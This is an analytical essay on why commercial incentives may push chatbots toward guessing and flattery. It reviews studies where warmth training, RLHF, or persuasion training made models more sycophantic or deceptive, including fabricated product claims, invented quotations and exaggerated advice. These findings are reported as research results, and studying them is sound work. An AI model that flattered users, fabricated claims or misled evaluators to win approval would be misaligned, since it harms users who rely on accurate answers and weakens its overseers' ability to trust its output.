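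Grossman's argument requires that buyers can verify a statement at no cost and draw the right conclusion from silence, and Milgrom's requires that they can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Few chatbot users know which tests a developer has run, so they won't notice when an unflattering one is missing. In one version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports the favourable data and withholds the rest. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but they can't easily rerun a developer's tests on private conversations. Even published "hallucination rates" are hard to compare when the term has more than one meaning.

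Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that when a product has several attributes and buyers want different things, firms may not disclose its quality, whether good or bad, even if disclosure costs nothing. Chatbots fit this description, since a novelist may welcome guesses that a pharmacist would not. Publishing a high abstention rate would attract some customers and put off others.

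In practice, sellers often don't voluntarily disclose the quality of what they sell, according to Dranove and Jin's review, which concentrates on healthcare, education and finance. They see this as a reason for third parties to publish ratings. They also describe cases where sellers used private information to raise their ratings in ways that harmed customers. Similarly, if a chatbot ranking counts only right answers, a developer can raise its rating by letting the model guess.

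### Competition over accuracy

Some economic models suggest that competition helps users. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), firms compete for users by making predictions, and each user picks a firm that predicts correctly for her, choosing at random if several do. A monopolist would maximize accuracy, but firms with rivals also have to consider which users the others already serve well. The paper finds that when one firm acts to increase its market share, the other's share grows too, and that competition leaves users better off.

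This favorable result assumes that users go to whichever firm is right, but buyers of a credence good can't tell which firm that is. Firms also have no reason to abstain, because only correct predictions win users, just as only correct answers score on an accuracy benchmark.

Costs can weaken a developer's incentive to improve its model. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a model by Taitler and Ben-Porat in which a chatbot competes with a forum where people answer each other's questions. As users move to the chatbot, the forum produces less of the material that could improve answers. The chatbot's revenue-maximizing owner rarely pays for training to raise quality. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) examines how much quality a profit-seeking developer should pay for, but leaves out competition. It also treats quality as a single quantity that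 depends on the model's size and training data, so its analysis doesn't separate developers whose models guess from those whose models abstain.

### What each source of revenue rewards

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's four main sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, business contracts, usage-based fees from developers, and advertising. The incentives described here are inferred from how customers pay, not from measurements of what companies do.

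A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for ten answers as for a thousand, but each answer adds to the developer's computing costs. The developer earns more when subscribers renew, so it has an incentive to give answers they will remember as good, including pleasant answers whose errors they never notice, and to avoid noticeable errors and frustrating abstentions.

Business customers can detect errors more easily. They can try a model on their own records before signing, and they lose money if it misinforms their clients. A developer selling to them should therefore want a higher threshold. Fees based on use can weaken this incentive, since a wrong answer can bring in as much as a right one of the same length until the customer switches to a rival. The developer's profits also depend on how its customers compete with each other. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026)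 models firms that buy access to a model and train it further for their own products. Stronger price competition leads these firms to use less data for this training, which can reduce the model provider's profits, while stronger quality competition always raises them.

A developer that sells advertising earns more when people use its chatbot often and talk about things they might buy. If the chatbot declines to answer a question, the conversation may end before it can show another ad. But people won't take shopping advice from a chatbot they distrust, so errors can also hurt an advertising business.

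OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and shows them to free users and subscribers to its Go plan, as Li Jia reported in *ChatGPT广告业务年化营收破10亿美元，OpenAI再添变现引擎* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. By 31 August the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Wallstreetcn had put OpenAI's total revenue at $40 billion two weeks earlier, so ads brought in about 2.5% of it. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies had complained only days earlier that the ads weren't performing. In October OpenAI introduced a visual format and more tools for measuring the effect of ads (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). By late that month the ad programme covered 89 countries.

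OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The system that picks the ads runs separately from the one that writes replies (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). The ad system uses a language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns of conversation, then holds an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). Keeping the two systems separate makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable answer, but it doesn't remove the broader incentive to train a model that people use more often. Ads can't explain why OpenAI's 2025 models guessed so much, because ChatGPT had no ads then. Anthropic advertises its chatbot as ad-free, which suggests that it expects some customers to value the absence of ads.

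### Whether users would abandon a model that abstains

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in 2025 that OpenAI's proposed remedy for hallucinations would kill ChatGPT. He wrote that users would quickly leave if the chatbot said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. He had seen people engage less with an air-quality display when it flagged uncertain readings. He also argued that checking a model's confidence takes too much computing for a cheap consumer service, though it could be worthwhile in fields such as chip design, where mistakes are expensive. In the terms of the example, Xing thinks that an abstention costs the developer more than an error does.

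Some models now abstain that often on hard questions. Claude Opus 4.5, released after Xing's article, left about a third of the SimpleQA questions unanswered in Kalai and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, released before the article, had abstained on 52%. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, so a developer can release a model that often abstains on a hard test without ruining its business.

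But this doesn't refute Xing's prediction about everyday use. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, and people who ask a chatbot to edit a letter or explain a recipe will see far fewer abstentions. Nobody has shown what would happen if a popular chatbot declined 30% of ordinary requests, and a model could avoid guessing at birthdays while abstaining far less often than that.

His point about computing is stronger. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested requires generating two answers and comparing them, so it at least doubles the computing. The table applies the example's invented payoffs to their results and shows the average gain per question from adding the check, before subtracting the cost of the computing.

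| | Developer's gain | User's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 0 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Grok 4 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The check would be worth ten times as much to a GPT-5 user as to the developer. If the extra computing cost 0.1 per question, none of the four developers would pay for it, although every user would benefit by more than that. The gains would be smaller for everyone on easier questions, where there are fewer errors to catch.

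A developer doesn't have to check every answer by generating a second one to compare. In a study by He and colleagues, a small model learned, without such comparisons, to abstain more when the prompt set a higher accuracy target. Most of the extra computation happens during training, so the developer can spread its cost over every question the model later receives.

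## Experiments on models: training for warmth, approval or sales

Economic theory can suggest what a developer would want its chatbot to do, but not how training it towards that goal changes the chatbot. Researchers can test this by training an existing model to sound kind, please raters or make sales, and comparing its truthfulness before and after. Training a second copy in some other way lets them separate the effect of the goal from the effect of further training. Most of these experiments used small or old models, so they are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size in current products.

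### Training for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made five models sound warmer and then counted their mistakes. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated to a public collection and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. The warm style included empathy, informal language, words such as "we", and phrases that validate the user. They then fine-tuned the five models, training the finished models a little further to imitate the rewritten replies. The models were GPT-4o and four with downloadable weights: Mistral Small, Alibaba's Qwen and two sizes of Meta's Llama.

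The test questions all had clear answers. There were 500 trivia questions (from the TriviaQA benchmark), 500 about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 from medical exams (MedQA), and 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical questions to sound like someone asking about a brother or a daughter. The models answered in their own words, GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a sample of the grades. The researchers excluded refusals and "I don't know" replies, except on the disinformation prompts, where a refusal counted as correct. The error rates are therefore mostly shares of the questions a model answered, not of all questions.

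Before the warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary, published under the same title, gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

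The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question. In some versions the user mentioned a feeling, flattered the model or said a lot was at stake. In others the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
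|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A statement about the stakes | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages come from several regressions and don't match perfectly. In the regression used for the last row, the gap for plain questions is 6.8 points.

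The article's abstract gives a much larger effect, 10 to 30 points. The averages in the table are all well below 30, and the average for plain questions is below 10. The range probably describes particular combinations of model, task and message, though the main text doesn't specify which results it covers. For an ordinary question with no emotion or false belief attached, 7.4 points is the better summary. That is still a large increase for models that made few mistakes to begin with. Averaged over the four tasks, errors rose by 60% relative to the original rate.

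The article also reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. This increase is relative, whereas the 11 points in the table are absolute. If both figures describe the same answers, the original models answered incorrectly on roughly 27% of the questions that included a false belief, and the warm models on roughly 38%. So the original models were fairly sycophantic even before the warmth training.

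### Whether warmth was the cause

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smallest model was the exception, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

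The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The cold models also made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. If the conversations or the extra training had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models' error rates should have risen too.

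This check has weaknesses. A concise style may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to emotion, and the researchers trained the cold version of GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one because its training was unstable. They also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o softened some facts while adding warmth, the models would have learned from slightly less accurate examples.

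Telling a model to be warm in its standing instructions, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and up to 12 for the larger Llama.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source, almost ten times as many, and trained three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the benchmarks that both studies used. In each pair, the first figure is for the original replies and the second is for the warm rewrites.

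| | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2, −6 | −9, −9 | −2, −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −14, −5 | −3, −2 | −10, −9 |

Fine-tuning on warm replies did more damage than fine-tuning on the original replies in four of the nine pairs, less in four and the same in one. The average loss was 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. In this experiment, the warm tone did not add to the damage from fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

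The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used far more training data, which gives a model more opportunity to forget what it had learned. They also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and Ibrahim and colleagues had likewise found little effect on multiple-choice questions. Warmth may do most of its harm in free-form answers, where a model can soften or omit a correction.

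A second experiment by Shi and colleagues supports a version of the original claim. They built a smaller training set from material that closely matched their tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone varied with the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user wanted agreement, and warm for emotional support. With this data, most of the damage to factual accuracy disappeared even when every reply was warm. But on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the three models lost 23, 9 and 13 points when trained on uniformly warm replies. When the tone varied, the first and third models lost 8 and 6 points, and the second gained 20. Part of that difference may come from the firm replies, which in effect trained the models to disagree.

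A developer can probably make a model warm without making it much less accurate if it also trains the model to correct people. Warmth training alone is riskier, and the extra errors are likely to occur mostly with users who are sad or mistaken. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than theirs, and that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare. But smaller companies that build companion chatbots often use similarly simple fine-tuning.

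### Training on approval

The warm models learned to imitate a style and weren't rewarded for being liked. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does reward approval. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to score highly on it. If people can't always tell right answers from wrong ones, the main model could improve its score by becoming more convincing.

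Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 150 hours of human evaluation. In one task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The researchers compared evaluations of each model's output before and after RLHF.

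Training a language model with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, led evaluators to accept 9.4 percentage points more of its answers about stories. For programs, the increase was 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes, accepting 70% of the wrong answers about stories after the training, up from 47% before. The trained model invented quotations and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

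It is hard to treat this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, though other researchers have often cited it that way. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, re-examined the code and reports that the reward model never received the stories, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The main model received only a small part of each story, because the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (short chunks of text) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly and isn't rewarded for doing so, so it can only increase its reward by being more persuasive.

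Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They switched to a newer Llama model, gave it and the reward model the full story, and let the main model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original set-up had stayed close to 50%. In another run, they kept the newer model but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model, as in the original code. Accuracy then stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy falls didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't learn the right answers, but it can't fully explain the pattern.

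The re-examination covers only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. The criticism also applies less to the programming result, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and his co-authors replied that raters in practice often can't read long documents either, so limited information was part of the design, but they don't mention this in their paper.

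The evidence still supports a narrower finding. When neither the model nor its judge has the facts, training on approval can make false answers more convincing, and real people then accept more of them. A competent developer would try to avoid this on questions about a story, but it is harder to avoid on medical questions and others whose answers users can rarely check. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on users' feedback, rather than paid raters' judgments, has led to misleading behaviour in real products. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update used such feedback.

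### How approval becomes agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. To a first approximation, this happens when the reward model gives a higher average score to replies that endorse a user's mistaken belief than to replies that don't. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so if the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the model will endorse the belief more often, even if the best reply is a tactful correction. Shapira and colleagues found that such differences in average score were common in the reward models they tested, and that sycophancy shifted accordingly in every configuration. They propose penalizing agreement in the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

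The size of the gap depends on who or what provides the judgments. Researchers at Meta found that people's recorded preferences favour agreement only weakly, and often in cases where the user is right (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Developers increasingly use language models as judges instead, and give them written grading criteria. The Meta researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to make such a judge favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one set of criteria that emphasized it and one that suppressed it, then trained a small Llama model using each set.

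After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than their counterparts. (Agreement was inappropriate if the user's claim called for correction or qualification.) The effect is modest, given that the researchers had searched for the values most likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect from a product feature, without any training. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

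Studies disagree about whether RLHF causes sycophancy, and some of the disagreement may come from how they measure it. A common test asks a question, has the user push back, and counts how often the model changes its answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this mixes up how strongly the user's claim influences the model with how confident the model was in its first answer. The same small push will sway a model that gave its first answer a 55% probability but not one that gave it 95%. Post-training changes confidence far more than it changes the influence of the user's claim, so a change in how often a model switches doesn't prove that it has become more or less deferential.

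### Competing for sales, votes and likes

A business that uses a language model to write advertisements cares directly about approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over customers, voters and social media users. They gave the models real texts and told them to stay faithful to the source. The models wrote sales pitches from descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon, campaign speeches from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles.

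GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different characters. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts, and chose the one it preferred. El and Zou used these reactions in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the message the majority preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict each character's thoughts about the messages, so that it could learn which parts had worked.

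They then ran the trained models against the untrained ones on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check for deception. The table gives the results for two small models. A gain of 6 means the trained model won 56% of its contests with the untrained one. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

| | Gain over an even split (points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
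|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3, 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4, 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2, 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4, 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8, 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows under both methods. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from "at least 78" to 80.

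The abstract reports these results as relative increases, which sound more dramatic: 14% more deceptive marketing, 22% more election disinformation and 189% more disinformation on social media. The 189% is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with the deception from another. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which made only 6% more of its pitches deceptive, while the 14% increase in deception comes from training with text feedback.

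Deception did not consistently rise with success. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts won more likes while containing less disinformation. Some of the sales results may be noise, since repeated checks of pitches from the untrained Qwen varied by about a fifth of their average. The check for disinformation was also rough. It flagged any message that introduced a number missing from the source, so it would have flagged a true statistic and passed a false claim without numbers.

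El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, whose characters were described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Deceptive sales pitches again became more common, by 18% on average, but social media disinformation rose by only 9% and election disinformation didn't change on average. Of the original findings about falsehoods, only the one on sales clearly held for the new audience, and it was the smallest in absolute terms.

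### What a simulated audience leaves out

GPT-4o-mini may prefer different things from people. El and Zou checked this for the sales task by showing 49 pairs of pitches to 38 people. The participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, which is almost exactly the simulated result. The statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from the same 38 people judging the same pairs, so the finding is less certain than it looks. It is still reasonable evidence that the simulated customers shared some tastes with real ones.

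But neither audience received the product. A real customer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller. Voters can hear from a candidate's opponents, and social media users can look up a death toll. The characters could do none of this, so the experiment measures the reward for deception before anyone discovers it, which is when theory predicts the most deception. El and Zou accept that real users might penalize made-up claims and so reduce the problem.

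The study also can't show what a company would do with such a model. A firm might check its advertisements for false claims before using them, especially since American law forbids deceptive ones. Suppliers can also refuse to train a model. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

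### Merchants whose reputation can fall

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the missing consequences in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. They built a simulated marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, with language models as the merchants. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of a product's true features, then wrote its own listing. The researchers had the full product record, so they could measure fabrication, the share of a merchant's added claims that were false or unsupported.

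Asking the models to be honest had little effect. With a standard instruction to be truthful, the fabrication rate under competitive pressure was still 63–80%, depending on the model. Of the six wordings the researchers tried, including an ethical appeal and a checklist, only a warning of a reputation penalty made a large difference, and only for two of the four models, where it cut the rate to between 40% and 50%. When language models acted as buyers, they chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

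The marketplace couldn't check the claims, so its penalty relied on customer complaints. These are unreliable, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake and some misled ones never notice. Yang and colleagues set the loss of reputation after each round at

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

where r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. A merchant with a complaint rate below 7.5% loses nothing, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation they kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a simpler penalty proportional to complaints. The middle term makes a top-rated merchant lose 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation for the same excess of complaints. The reason is that customers check trusted sellers less, so each false claim by such a seller produces fewer complaints.

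A merchant with a poor reputation sold less, so the penalty protected customers even from merchants that went on lying. But the penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. Fabrication fell only when the researchers added a short note after any round in which a merchant's score had dropped. In it they told the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them, without mentioning honesty. When the merchant also kept the lesson in memory for later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the memory, the merchants went back to lying whenever their reputation recovered.

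Yang and colleagues describe the result as self-interested honesty. A generic note at the same moments had no effect, which shows that the content of the note mattered. However, every merchant who received the real note at those moments also suffered the penalty. They also report that when a version of the note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if lying carried no penalty. The wording may therefore have caused much of the honesty, and the penalty may mainly have determined when the merchant saw the note.

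The penalty also works only if misled customers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. As the two rates converge, complaints become less informative and the scheme eventually fails. Complaints would therefore help least with credence goods such as medical advice, whose quality customers struggle to judge even after buying. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows only how a finished model reacts to news about its reputation. A developer that lost customers would more likely respond by changing the model.

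### Advisers who want a different outcome

Sellers and advisers can also mislead without inventing anything, by being vague. Crawford and Sobel published the standard economic account of this in 1982. Suppose a roofer knows how much work a roof needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The customer wants to buy exactly that amount, and the roofer wants to sell 0.12 more. If the customer believed exact figures, the roofer would add 0.12 to each one. A customer who expected this would subtract 0.12, which would give the roofer a reason to add more, and exact figures would become useless.

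The customer can still believe the roofer if her message is vague. With a bias of 0.12, she can credibly report only whether the roof needs less or more than 0.26. The customer then buys the middle of the reported range, either 0.13 or 0.63. If the roof needs exactly 0.26, the roofer would like to sell 0.38, which is halfway between those two amounts, so both messages suit her equally. If the roof needs less than 0.26, she prefers the lower message, and if it needs more, she prefers the higher one, so she has no reason to lie. A smaller bias allows more and narrower ranges, such as seven with a bias of 0.01.

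In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the roofer's position. They told each model the true number, its own bias and the payoffs, and had it send one message. In some prompts they told it to maximize its own payoff, in some they stressed honesty, and in some they did neither. They excluded Llama 3.3 70B from the pooled results because it often didn't follow the required format.

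The models typically gave a precise number, but it was the true number plus their bias, so they reported 0.52 for a roof that needed 0.40. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Stressing honesty made almost no difference, nor did telling the models to maximize their payoff. They gave the true number only when the bias was zero, so changing the incentive did more than asking for honesty, as it had in the marketplace.

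Some of the models could use the vaguer strategy. When the researchers revealed how many ranges the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct one in 84–99% of its messages, while the four models without extended reasoning never did. But following the theory usually left the models worse off, because the experiment scored messages as if the receiver had learned from many earlier ones how to interpret them. When the bias is 0.12, such a receiver subtracts the 0.12 the adviser added and finds the true number. By the game's measure, the adviser then loses 0.014 on average, compared with 0.050 for the vague strategy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness works better.

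The exaggeration is harmless only to a receiver who expects it. Someone who takes the figure at face value buys 0.52, the amount the adviser wanted. A person who asks a chatbot for advice only once has no earlier reports to learn from, and may not know that the chatbot's developer has an interest in the answer.

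## Experiments on people: what users reward

A developer profits from a chatbot's flattery or false confidence only if people respond well to it. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing people different answers and asking which they prefer, how much they trust the source and whether they would use it again. They have also analysed several hundred thousand votes from public leaderboards.

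### Affirming people who were in the wrong

The best-known experiments concern personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other developers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as forging a signature. The researchers chose only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

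On the general requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The models also endorsed 51% of the Reddit authors and 47% of the harmful acts. The article's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This matches the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), although the wording suggests a relative increase. The last two gaps count the human rate as zero, which for the Reddit posts is a result of how the researchers selected them.

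The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. For the median model, only 1,432 replies to the harmful statements counted, so a typical model explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the 6,560.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or critical chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the effect of the agreeable version on a seven-point scale, with the relative change in brackets.

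| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Yet people rated the agreeable replies 9–15% higher for quality and trusted their source 6–9% more. They also gave ratings about 13% higher for how likely they were to return for similar advice.

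The reply had the same effect on people's judgments whether it sounded warm or mechanical, and whether they were told it came from a human or an AI. They did trust it less when told it came from an AI. The effects were stronger among participants who considered the adviser objective.

The experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so some of the preference for agreement may be a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as agreement. They also measured only whether people intended to come back, so the results don't show how many did.

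### How much affirmation is appropriate

Endorsing someone's conduct is different from stating a factual falsehood. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user while contradicting what they said. Unlike a date of birth, the reply can't be checked against a record. The study is therefore evidence about bad advice rather than hallucination, and it doesn't show that users would reward a model for agreeing that London is the capital of France.

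When there is no fact to check against, researchers need another standard for how often a model should agree. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the *Science* article's standard in a letter to the journal, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not resemble ordinary social life, and that people flatter each other too. Meng also warned that less sycophantic models might lose some of the "perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

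In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors agreed that no single human standard is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had used the judgments of strangers with no stake in the dispute as their standard, and paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether friends and relatives would agree with the user more or less often than strangers would.

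Meng's objection weakens the 49% figure more than it weakens the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and didn't need a human standard. But the third experiment has a related problem, because nobody independently judged who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts. Some of the participants who became less willing to apologize may have done nothing wrong.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

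People might tire of flattery after enough of it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested longer use in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their team included researchers from both the warmth study and the *Science* article. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot at all. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. A second model call removed any affirming language from the neutral version's replies, which provided a neutral comparison that the *Science* experiments lacked.

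Throughout the three weeks, users of the agreeable version found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice than users of the other versions. They increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them, and by the end they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

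In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The agreeable version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Nearly half the participants preferred a version that didn't simply agree with them, a sizeable market for a developer that wants to build one.

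People ask for something different in advance. In another of the team's experiments, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted. They considered understanding and validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them, but valued practical information equally from both. The wording of a question can also change the result. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), when users were asked for their immediate preference, they favoured a model's original replies over those of a version with further training. This preference disappeared when the researchers asked them to take self-discovery into account, though the other version didn't win a clear majority.

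People rated agreement more highly, both in one-off ratings and over three weeks, but said they preferred information. These results don't show what users do when nobody is paying them. Participants in the three-week study dropped out of the agreeable, neutral and challenging groups at similar rates, but they earned a bonus for finishing.

### Guesses, refusals and hedges

Users also influence whether a model guesses. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues had 599 Americans each rate 18 responses to questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct, and others were false but written to look similar. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 responses were refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question."

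Participants could partly tell which answers were false, and rated them about 0.8 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were still far more satisfied with a false answer than with none. A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2 for satisfaction, close to the minimum of 1. Correct answers averaged roughly 2.3 points above such a refusal, and false ones 1.6. If a refusal counts as zero, a developer who trained a model on these ratings would give a wrong answer about two thirds of the credit for a right one, whereas an accuracy benchmark would give it none.

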